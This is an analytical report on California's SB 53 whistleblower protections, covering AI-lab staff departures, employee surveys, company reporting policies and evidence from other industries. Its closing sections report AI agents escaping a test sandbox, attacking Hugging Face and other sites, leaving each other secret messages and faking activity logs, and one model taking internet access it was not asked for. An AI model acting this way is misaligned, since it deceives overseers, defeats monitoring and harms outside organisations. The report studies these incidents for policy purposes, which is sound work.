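Coxon, Turner and Kokotajlo testified to the New York City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that Coxon said he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs". Turner and Kokotajlo warned of an AI arms race. Press accounts of the hearing describe forecasts and criticism of the companies' culture, but mention no previously undisclosed test result or incident.

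Menin asked the companies to quantify the risk of a catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, answered, "I don't know." If that was true, Coxon and OpenAI disagreed about how fast to proceed when nobody knew the risk, not about a figure that the company was keeping from the public.

Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Dwyer, when asked about the three dismissals, said she had not taken part in the decision and that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. The council was considering a bill that would give whistleblowers a share of AI companies' fines for breaking the law. Such a reward would encourage people to report violations, but few of the departing employees had alleged any.

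### The reasons people gave

The departures and dismissals described above involve 21 people. The table sorts them by the main reason they gave publicly for leaving, or by their account of why the company dismissed them.

| Main reason given | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement over priorities or direction | Saunders, Kokotajlo, Leike, Adler, Sharma, Turner, Coxon | 7 |
| Loss of resources | None as the main reason; Leike as a further one | 0 |
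| Alleged retaliation | Aschenbrenner, Korbak, Balesni, Wang | 4 |
| Knowledge of a specific hidden danger | None | 0 |
| A career reason, or no reason reported at the time | Sutskever, Schulman, Brundage, Kirchner, Burns, Wu, Uesato, Bills, Burda, Markov | 10 |

Sharma fits only loosely in the first row because his warning was so broad. Among the alleged retaliation cases, two involved warnings that came closest to identifying a specific danger. Aschenbrenner had written a memo about weak security, and the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026 had warned about designs that would make models harder to monitor. The researchers' warning is especially relevant to whistleblower protections because AI companies closely guard their model designs, and outsiders cannot easily tell what is changing. However, the researchers were arguing about what companies might build, and did not accuse OpenAI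 of concealing a catastrophic risk in a particular model.

OpenAI's exit agreements forbade criticism in early 2024, which may explain why so many people in the last row said nothing. Contracts are less likely to have kept the people who did speak from giving their real reasons. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, and he said he left because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders. Coxon criticized Anthropic openly, accusing it of gambling with people's lives, yet he volunteered that he had not seen it compromise safety.

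Confidentiality terms could still have kept any of them from describing a test result. But such terms don't normally stop someone from saying that they know of a serious danger and cannot discuss it, and none of the 21 seems to have given that as their reason for leaving. Those who stayed silent may have had an alarming secret or an ordinary grievance, since a contract would have kept them from discussing either.

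### How many people would have left anyway

The number of departures might still be informative if safety staff left much faster than other employees, but no AI company appears to have published turnover figures for its safety staff. The nearest comparison is from the venture capital firm SignalFire, which measured what share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at their company two years later. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports rates of 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

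OpenAI thus lost about a third of these employees in two years. At a steady rate, about four of 30 safety researchers would have left in the eight months from January to August 2024. Kokotajlo's estimate implies that about 14 did. Even if he was wrong by several people, ordinary turnover does not easily explain the difference.

The comparison is rough. According to 王's *人才反向流動8倍差距！Anthropic憑什麼讓OpenAI工程師投靠？*, a Chinese-language summary of a Business Insider report, SignalFire worked mainly from LinkedIn profiles. The departures were also connected, since people have less reason to stay once their managers have resigned and the company has dissolved their team. Something probably drove safety staff out of OpenAI in 2024, but one dispute among its leaders could have caused most of the exits.

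Nothing similar is visible at Anthropic. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 (thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), and only two of the 21 people in the table left it. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that half its employees had been there less than about nine months because it was hiring so quickly (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*, 2026), so Coxon's four months were not unusual. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Newly rich employees might leave (Palazzolo, *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*), so later departures will be harder to interpret.

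### Other explanations

The board crisis of November 2023 explains at least some of the departures from OpenAI. Sutskever had helped remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and seemed to disappear from the company after Altman returned. He had ample reason to leave regardless of what he thought of OpenAI's models, and he soon founded his own company. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had considered leaving before the crisis, but that the removal of three safety-minded directors "sort of sealed the deal".

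Competitors were also recruiting. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse. Safety was part of the attraction, and money may have been too. Leike went on to lead alignment science at Anthropic. In mid-2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion, so, as 王 notes, a recruit might have expected Anthropic's shares to rise more than OpenAI's. Schulman said he joined Anthropic to focus more on alignment, but he soon left for Mira Murati's new company, Thinking Machines.

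Disagreement over strategy can produce the same pattern even when the staff who leave know no secrets. Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic in 2021 (Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025)). Five years later, Coxon left Anthropic with much the same complaint about racing. People who choose long-term safety work are also more worried than most before they start, so they may leave worried without having learned anything alarming at work.

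According to Goldman, several prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, thought such fears were exaggerated. But Li co-led the Working Group whose report supported whistleblower protections. A person can doubt the forecasts of the staff who left and still want employees to be able to report what they find.

Finally, the 21 people are not a representative sample. Journalists write about employees who are senior or make striking statements, and rarely about those who leave quietly or stay because they trust the company. By Kokotajlo's count, about 16 safety researchers were still at OpenAI in August 2024, and they knew more about its latest models than he did. Some may have stayed because they saw no serious danger, and others because they hoped to reduce one or did not want to lose their equity. The list could also leave out the most important cases, because an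 employee who knew of a real danger but feared retaliation might not announce it on X.

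## Surveys, company policies and studies of whistleblowing in other industries

A survey could reach employees whom news coverage misses, but nobody appears to have published one that gives reliable percentages for AI companies. The stronger evidence on retaliation comes from other industries, where researchers can compare hundreds of frauds or thousands of complaints.

### Surveys of AI company employees

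The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees who want to raise concerns, has done most of the known surveying. Its founder, Karl Koch, and the researcher Abra Ganz reported in an opinion article, *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, that 100% of AIWI's respondents from frontier AI companies had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

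Ganz and Koch do not give the number of respondents, the date or the method of recruitment. If ten randomly chosen employees had all given that answer, as many as 26% of their colleagues could still plausibly feel confident (at the 95% confidence level). With 100 employees, the limit would fall to about 3%.

A larger sample would not solve the problem of who chooses to answer. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and 300 of them distrust the authorities. If 10% of the distrustful employees answer a survey and only 1% of the others do, 30 of the 37 respondents will be distrustful. The survey would suggest that 81% of the staff distrust the authorities, when the true figure is 30%. The bias could also run the other way, because the employees who most fear retaliation may avoid any survey about whistleblowing.

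AIWI has since designed a fuller survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. Any employee of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI or xAI may take part. The questions cover concerns employees could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosing them. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer.

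Because AIWI promises anonymity, it can't check respondents' identities. Instead, it tracks how they reached the survey, asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and looks for contradictions. It promises to collect no metadata but also describes how it monitors metadata on survey completion, which might put off a cautious employee. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not appear to have released any results.

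AIWI published some of its earlier findings in *AI Companies*, a campaign page that urges developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. In interviews, a "large share" of current and former insiders did not know of or understand their company's internal reporting system, though AIWI gives no count. One person it surveyed felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". If that expectation is common, a legal ban on retaliation may reassure employees less than lawmakers hoped, since it is much harder to prove that someone was denied a promotion for reporting than that they were fired for it.

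In 2024, TIME reported that employees of several AI companies had privately shared concerns for a government-commissioned study. One employee described a "lax approach to safety". The study named neither the employees nor their companies, so nobody else could check the claims. Researchers at the University of Manchester concluded that AI engineers recognise ethical risks but that workplace culture keeps them from acting, and they plan to test this with a larger survey. AIWI has compiled the stories of 6 named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous insiders from AI and other large technology companies.

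These accounts are good evidence that some employees are afraid to report concerns or don't know where to report them, but they don't show how many. An employer could find out more easily, because it can survey all its staff and see how many decline to answer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, sets a benchmark of at least 70% of staff agreeing in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear. No major AI company appears to have published such a result.

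### Company whistleblowing policies

In October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. In July 2025, AIWI and more than 35 signatories called on the other companies to publish theirs. One company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, but Koch would not name the company.

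The Future of Life Institute (2025) published some companies' own descriptions of their whistleblowing policies that November. xAI's policy covered only violations of law, so an employee worried about a danger that broke no law would have gained little beyond what Section 1102.5 already offered. OpenAI's policy also covered breaches of its safety framework, pressure to suppress concerns, and credible safety concerns that didn't involve a breach of a specific policy. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies covered all of these, as well as misleading statements to regulators or the public about AI capabilities. Neither OpenAI nor xAI set a deadline for responding to a report. OpenAI said its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures, but not reports made inside the company or to regulators.

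Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the document covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and unpublished policies deal with other misconduct. Employees can report anonymously through an outside service. Reports go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, or to its president if they concern Kaplan. AIWI credited Anthropic with being the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring how well its system works.

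On 12 January 2026, less than two weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI replaced its 3-page policy on raising concerns with a 13-page one. The new *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) invites reports of anything that could create a serious health or safety risk to society, whether or not it breaks a law. AIWI judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 earlier recommendations. OpenAI now promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. In some cases, it will also check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

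AIWI also found gaps between the policy and SB 53. The policy does not commit OpenAI to monthly updates throughout an investigation, quarterly reports to officers and directors, or a yearly notice of employees' rights, though OpenAI may do all of these in practice. The policy also does not clearly give employees an enforceable right, so someone who suffers retaliation might still have to rely on a statute.

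It is hard to tell how much SB 53 contributed to these changes. The timing is consistent with the law having an effect, but OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising its policy when it received the group's criticisms, and both companies were under pressure from the campaign. The law's influence is clearer at Meta, which used SB 53's wording when it told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a way for employees to report a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, five months after the duty to provide an internal channel began. If Meta is a large frontier developer, it was late unless its existing channels already met the requirement.

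SB 53 requires an internal reporting channel but not a public description of it. By June 2026, only two of the nine companies the institute assessed, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. The institute scored each company on 29 items, including anonymous reporting, bans on retaliation, investigation deadlines and protection for reports about AI safety. It gave a zero for any item on which it had no information.

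| Company | Published policy | Main evidence the institute rated | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Published policy | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | No | Answers to the institute's survey | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Published policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | No | Harassment policy and survey answers | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | Survey answers from 2025 | 1.0 |

Alibaba Cloud and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. The zeros may reflect secrecy more than poor protection, because a company that reveals nothing gets no points.

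The top three companies' scores are too close to rank them. The institute rated OpenAI and Anthropic mainly on public documents, but relied on Google's account of its unpublished policies. Assessors can also disagree about the same company. AIWI listed anonymous two-way communication among the strengths of OpenAI's 2024 policy, but the institute gave OpenAI zero for it in 2026.

All the companies did badly on checking whether their systems work. None scored a point for independent certification or for measuring outcomes such as retaliation complaints or the satisfaction of people who reported. Only Meta earned points in this category, for training its staff. Some companies elsewhere do publish statistics about whistleblowing cases, including 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study that AIWI cites.

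A company with a good written policy can still treat its critics harshly. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. According to Transformer, Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook, from promoting her critical book about the company. An AI researcher at Meta could reasonably take that dispute as a warning, even though it was not about AI risk.

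### Who exposes wrongdoing and what happens to them

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for about 17% of detections, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. These companies already had to publish audited accounts, so the study shows that employees can expose frauds that mandatory disclosure and audits missed.

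Of the employees who blew the whistle and were publicly named, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed as a result.

For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 whistleblowers, not only in fraud cases, chosen at random from lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases covered 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. Beri and Baker recorded up to 58 details about each case from interviews, news reports and academic work. Organisations retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers. The figure is a range because Beri and Baker could not establish what had happened in every case. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57%.

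Neither study measures an ordinary employee's risk of retaliation for making a report. Both include only people whose reports became known, and retaliation can itself make a case famous. An employee who told a manager about a problem and saw it fixed would probably appear in neither. On the other hand, people who expected the worst retaliation may never have spoken up, so the studies also leave out some of the employees that protections are meant to help.

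Half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. AIWI cites SEC figures that suggest reporting internally is riskier than going outside. About 75% of the people who received SEC awards in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in the retaliation cases that the agency documented. Because these figures describe different groups, they support only a very rough estimate that internal reporters face about six times the risk of everyone else. A higher risk for internal reporters makes sense, because a company can't easily punish someone for a confidential report it doesn't know about.

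A company with more internal reports isn't necessarily behaving worse. A 2020 George Washington University study, which AIWI also cites, covered nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to pay less in government fines and face fewer material lawsuits. The correlation alone can't show whether the reports helped managers fix problems early or well-run companies simply encouraged more reports.

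### Measuring the effect of retaliation costs

To test whether fear of retaliation keeps people silent, researchers need something that changes how much people lose from retaliation without changing how much wrongdoing there is to report. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos used unemployment insurance for this purpose, studying workplace safety complaints to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

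They reason that a worker who notices a hazard may fear being fired for reporting it. When her state raises unemployment benefits, losing her job costs her less, but the hazard stays the same. If more workers in the state then complain, it may be because being fired would cost them less.

Complaints might have risen anyway, perhaps because of a nationwide safety campaign. The researchers therefore compared the change in states that raised benefits with the change over the same period in states that did not. Suppose complaints rose from 20 to 25 per 1,000 workplaces in the first group and from 20 to 22 in the second. The second group's increase of 2 is an estimate of how much complaints would have risen in the first group without the higher benefits. The estimated effect is therefore 5 minus 2, or 3 extra complaints per 1,000 workplaces.

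This comparison works only if complaints would have followed similar trends in both groups of states had benefits stayed the same. A state that raised benefits during a local industrial boom might have had more accidents to report anyway. Researchers can check whether complaints were already diverging before benefits changed, and can account for local economic conditions.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that workers filed more complaints when unemployment benefits were higher. This is better evidence that fear of retaliation suppresses reports than famous cases are, because it takes account of people who would otherwise have kept quiet. The study does not directly test a legal ban on retaliation. Federal law already forbade employers to punish workers for complaining to OSHA, and some workers evidently still needed more financial security before they would complain. A ban such as SB 53's should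 encourage reports to the extent that employees believe it will protect them from losing income or compensate them if they do.

### Rewards and false reports

Rewards can encourage people to report wrongdoing when protection alone would not. Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Such lawsuits are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in industries where these rewards were not available. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

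The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Beri and Baker recommend a similar scheme for AI, citing a 2023 review of experiments that found rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The same review found conflicting evidence on whether money weakens people's moral reasons for reporting. At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had a moral motive, and at least 27% had a financial one. But only four had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample provides little evidence of how others would have responded to the offer of a reward.

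SB 53 offers no reward. If California paid whistleblowers 10–30% of the law's maximum penalty of $1 million, one would get $100,000 to $300,000 for a single violation. That might cover legal fees and some months without work, but it would not replace the $2 million in equity that the researcher in the earlier example stood to lose. A reward that large would require much larger penalties.

Opponents of SB 53 worried about mistaken or abusive reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. These figures don't show how many tips were false, because the agency pays only when a case brings in more than $1 million in penalties, which can take years, and many tips are honest but concern something minor or outside its powers. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often false tips succeed. If companies expected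 to be punished whether or not they obeyed the law, they would have less reason to obey it.

Sorting the tips takes a lot of work, however. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 SEC employees do it, which comes to at least 500 tips each per year. An AI office would probably receive far fewer tips. AIWI's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, which commented on an early draft of the bill, estimated that only hundreds or low thousands of people would be in a position to report a critical risk. If there were 2,000 such people and 2% made a report each year, the state would receive 40 reports a year.

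### How far the findings apply to AI companies

Fraud investigators and safety inspectors can check for past or present problems by comparing a company's accounts with its bank records or visiting its factory. An employee at an AI company may instead believe that a model will become dangerous once its developer gives it more autonomy. As AIWI pointed out, something that later proves catastrophic may at first just "look odd". Even if no disaster follows, the employee may have been right about the risk.

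The findings on fraud therefore apply best to reports that a developer has broken SB 53's disclosure rules. In the earlier example of the test that nobody ran, an investigator could ask for the logs. The findings apply less well to reports of catastrophic risk itself. Judging such a risk is different from judging whether fraud occurred, so studies of fraud can't show how often these reports would be accurate. The OSHA study is more useful for predicting whether employees would report such risks, since people deciding whether to speak up fear for their jobs in either case.

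SB 53 is hard to study because it reaches only a handful of companies and took effect for all of them on the same day. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos could compare many workplaces in states that changed their benefits with many in states that did not. If reports increased after SB 53 took effect, researchers would struggle to separate the law's effect from that of more capable models or the attack on Hugging Face.

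Anonymity may also protect AI employees less, because only a few of them may know the result of a particular test. The median organisation in Beri and Baker's sample had about 38,000 employees, far more than the number of specialists at a frontier developer.

Because AI employees may have so much equity at stake, the size of the OSHA effect is a poor guide to how they would respond. California's maximum unemployment benefit was $450 a week in 2025, or $11,700 over the usual 26 weeks. That could matter to a warehouse worker, but it is about 0.6% of the researcher's $2 million. The study supports the idea that employees report more when retaliation costs them less, but for well-paid AI staff the cost would have to fall much further. They would need to believe that a court could restore their equity or make the company pay for it.

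Even an employee who felt completely safe from retaliation might see little point in reporting to an office that could not understand her report. The SEC has long experience with accounting fraud, whereas California is only beginning to build expertise in AI. Ganz and Koch noted that the Attorney General's office had announced plans to hire an AI expert, and they hoped SB 53 would push the state to develop the expertise it lacked. The federal government may not be much better placed. Cybersecurity Dive reported on a 2026 survey of 111 national security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology. One of the survey's main findings was that the government cannot verify AI companies' claims.

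Doubt about the authorities can deter people almost as much as fear of their employer. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 43% of the whistleblowers had feared retaliation before they spoke, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their reports.

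## Whether disclosure duties would have brought out the same facts

An employee's report gives the state new information only if the company would not have disclosed it. SB 53's disclosure duties are meant to make companies report such information themselves, so the case for a separate whistleblower chapter depends on where those duties fail.

### Four conditions for a disclosure duty to work

A company's report informs the state about a risk only if four conditions hold:

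- the people who prepare the report know the fact;
- a duty covers it;
- the company reports it truthfully;
- redactions leave enough of the report to be useful.

If one of these fails, an employee who knows the fact may be able to supply it.

The people who prepare a report may not know all the facts. The 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident runs from its discovery, so it never starts for an incident that nobody has noticed. OpenAI spent months trying to find out what its agents had done besides breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. By the end of September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity and was analysing about 50 petabytes of training and evaluation data, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). The search used about 7,000 graphics processors and cost more than $500,000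 a day. An employee can help if she saw something that never reached her managers, but not if nobody saw it.

SB 53's disclosure duties also have large gaps. LawAI points out that a company does not have to tell the state about a specific and substantial danger to public safety, although a covered employee may. Ganz and Koch add that a developer does not have to update its published assessment when it discovers a new danger in a released model. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), supports their reading, since it requires transparency reports only at a release, and the periodic summaries to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) cover only internal use.

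The state has no routine way to check whether a report is true. SB 53 punishes false statements, but someone must first discover them.

Redaction hides more from the public than from the state. The right to redact applies to documents a developer publishes, while incident reports go to Cal OES, which may pass them to lawmakers. However, CalMatters (2025) noted that even lawmakers may receive redacted copies.

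Legislators can require companies to disclose more facts, but that alone would not let the state verify them, because a company willing to mislead the state in a short report could also do so in a longer one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an important fact about risk has a 90% chance of being known to the right people in the company, a 50% chance of being covered by a disclosure duty, a 90% chance of being reported truthfully and a 95% chance of not being redacted. The state or the public would then learn the fact about 38% of the time. If legislators widened the duties to cover everything, the figure would rise to about 77%. Most of the remaining failures would come from ignorance and false reports, which no wording of the duty can prevent. In practice the chances are not independent, because a company has most reason to mislead officials about the facts that would damage it most.

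### The facts of 2024 under SB 53's duties

The table applies this test to five facts that insiders brought to light, most of them in 2024. It assumes that SB 53's duties were in force at the time and covered the companies and models involved. The second assumption is generous, because OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 with less computing power than the law's threshold.

| Fact | What the duties would have required | Would the company's reports have revealed it? | Main gap |
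|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India without the safety board's approval | A transparency report, unless the test counted as an evaluation, and any review the framework promised | Probably not | Verification |
| Memo about weak security at OpenAI | A description of how the company secures unreleased weights | No | Coverage |
| Compressed tests of GPT-4o | A summary of risk assessments and their results | Only in part | Coverage |
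| Safety team's computing power far below the promised 20% | Nothing | No | Coverage |
| Exit agreements that threatened vested equity | Nothing | No | Coverage |

The test in India is the hardest case for disclosure duties. A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a new model available to others, but not when it does so mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Microsoft could have argued that a quiet trial on Bing was an evaluation. If a report had been due, OpenAI would have had to write it, even though Microsoft ran the test and, by one account, OpenAI's leaders did not know of it. Microsoft also denied at first that the test had used GPT-4. The ban on false statements would have made that denial riskier, but a penalty of at most $1 million is tiny for Microsoft, and the spokesperson may have believed what he said. Microsoft would have found the use of GPT-4 much harder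 to deny if an investigator had held records of the test.

The same problem appears in Mira Murati's testimony about a skipped review. If Altman had told colleagues that the company's lawyers had cleared a model, the staff who wrote the transparency report might have repeated the claim in good faith.

The security memo would have stayed hidden for a different reason. A large developer can satisfy SB 53 by listing its security controls without saying where they fall short, and it may redact details that would help an attacker. It must report a theft of model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Legislators could close much of this gap by requiring confidential reports of serious weaknesses. But Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo contained his judgment of OpenAI's security, and executives who disagreed with him could have honestly told the state that they thought the security was adequate.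 Officials would then have needed the memo, or a security test of their own, to learn of the dispute.

Under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to summarise its catastrophic risk assessments for GPT-4o, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The law does not require a company to say how many days the tests took or which planned tests it dropped. This gap is the easiest to close, because companies already keep such records and dates are hard to dispute.

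OpenAI publicly promised the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power. SB 53 would have made the promise binding only if OpenAI had put it in its framework. The law's ban on false statements would not have helped much, since a promise that a company makes sincerely and later breaks was not false when it was made. State Senator Josh Becker proposed a more direct remedy in October 2026. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) reports that his bill would require major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, publish what they spend and submit to independent verification. Without verification, a company could meet its percentage by relabelling ordinary product work as safety research.

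SB 53's disclosure duties don't cover employment contracts. A duty to publish exit papers would have revealed the threat to vested equity immediately, since a contract's wording is easy to verify. The law instead forbids contracts that prevent protected reports, which addresses the harm but doesn't reveal which companies have used such terms.

Four of the five gaps are therefore mainly gaps in coverage. Someone sceptical of whistleblower protections could fairly conclude that the events of 2024 support wider disclosure duties instead. But legislators can write a duty only for a subject they have thought of. They might have thought on their own to ask about testing time, but they are much less likely to have asked for exit papers whose signers had promised not to acknowledge that the papers existed. Insiders had to reveal these facts before anyone could propose a rule to bring out similar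 ones.

### Compliance in 2026

Much of what SB 53 requires companies to send to the state is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies have sent it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local.

Two annual reports that begin in 2027 should provide more information. Cal OES will report on incidents, and the Attorney General must report, with names removed, on what covered employees have told the office. The Attorney General's report may give the first indication of how often employees use the new protections.

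The best-documented dispute about compliance is still the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without promised safeguards against deception and sabotage. Midas could base the complaint on public documents, and to that extent the disclosure duties worked as their supporters hoped. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that the company was treating a model as "High" risk in cybersecurity for the first time, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. Midas reads OpenAI's framework as requiring the safeguards at that level.

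The published documents were not enough to settle the argument. OpenAI's defence depended on its claim that the model could not operate independently for long periods, but Nolan reported that the company had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. Midas replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, did not think the framework's wording was ambiguous.

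Although anyone can interpret the wording, only someone inside OpenAI would know whether members of the advisory group had disagreed about the model's autonomy, or whether staff understood the framework this way before the release. The complaint identified a possible violation, but an employee could have supplied the evidence needed to judge it.

After the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly applied the same safeguards to its large-scale internal use of models. No public authority appears to have ruled on either allegation. Disputes like this give companies a reason to make vaguer promises, which would leave outsiders less to compare.

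### How the incidents of 2026 became known

The year's best-known incident came to light because the victim, Hugging Face, noticed it. The company shut down the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI then voluntarily disclosed its part in the attack.

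KQED warned in July that other developers' silence did not mean they had no similar incidents, and later reports showed that some did have them. Mission Local reported in September that Anthropic and Meta had publicised cases in which their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* later also named Google. A Reuters investigation revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. In late September OpenAI disclosed that a review had found its agents interacting in unexpected ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

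According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these incidents are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

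The known sources of these facts are a victim, a news agency, the companies themselves and a state investigation. None of the facts appears to have come from a report under SB 53's incident duty or from a whistleblower's report to the state, although a confidential report might leave no public trace. This is evidence against the claim that only insiders can reveal dangerous events.

It is weaker evidence that insiders had nothing to add. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state alleges the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. If some employees understood the signs and managers ignored them, one of those employees could have warned the state before July. But if everyone at OpenAI missed the signs, nobody could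 have reported them, and better monitoring was the only remedy.

### Whether the incidents were reportable

Two of the four headings in SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model, apply only if someone dies or is injured. Nobody is known to have died or been injured in any of these incidents, which rules out both headings. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which on the natural reading means harm on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The attackers reached five customer datasets at Hugging Face, and no published estimate of the damage from any of the incidents comes close to $1 billion.

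The remaining heading covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The enacted wording excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure how well the models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company, and it meant them to stay inside an isolated environment. The exclusion therefore probably does not apply to the escape, although KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

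It would more plausibly apply to a test of Anthropic's Mythos model that KQED describes. In April, a researcher asked an early version to escape from its closed environment and send a message from outside. The model did so, then gained access to the wider internet on its own. The researcher had asked for the escape but apparently not for the wider access, so even this case is not entirely clear.

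The agents that attacked Hugging Face left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local's account of METR's findings. Faking a log is deceptive and can defeat monitoring. Exploiting a software flaw to reach the internet also defeats a control, but it doesn't obviously involve deception.

The definition also requires that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". About 700 agents arguably showed this by attacking a real company for two and a half days without human direction. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and that nothing they did made a billion-dollar loss more likely.

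Cal OES took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told legislators on 10 August, about two weeks before METR published its findings, that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The state may already have known about the logs by then. A spokesperson later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it leaves unclear which part of the definition the attack failed to meet. A court could reasonably disagree with the office.

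Public accounts of the German website, the Australian data and the breaches at Anthropic, Google and Meta describe intrusions into other people's systems, not models deceiving their developers, so those incidents seem to fall outside the definition. SB 53 also contains no general duty to tell an outside organisation that a model has entered its systems. A developer could therefore delay telling a foreign government without violating the act.

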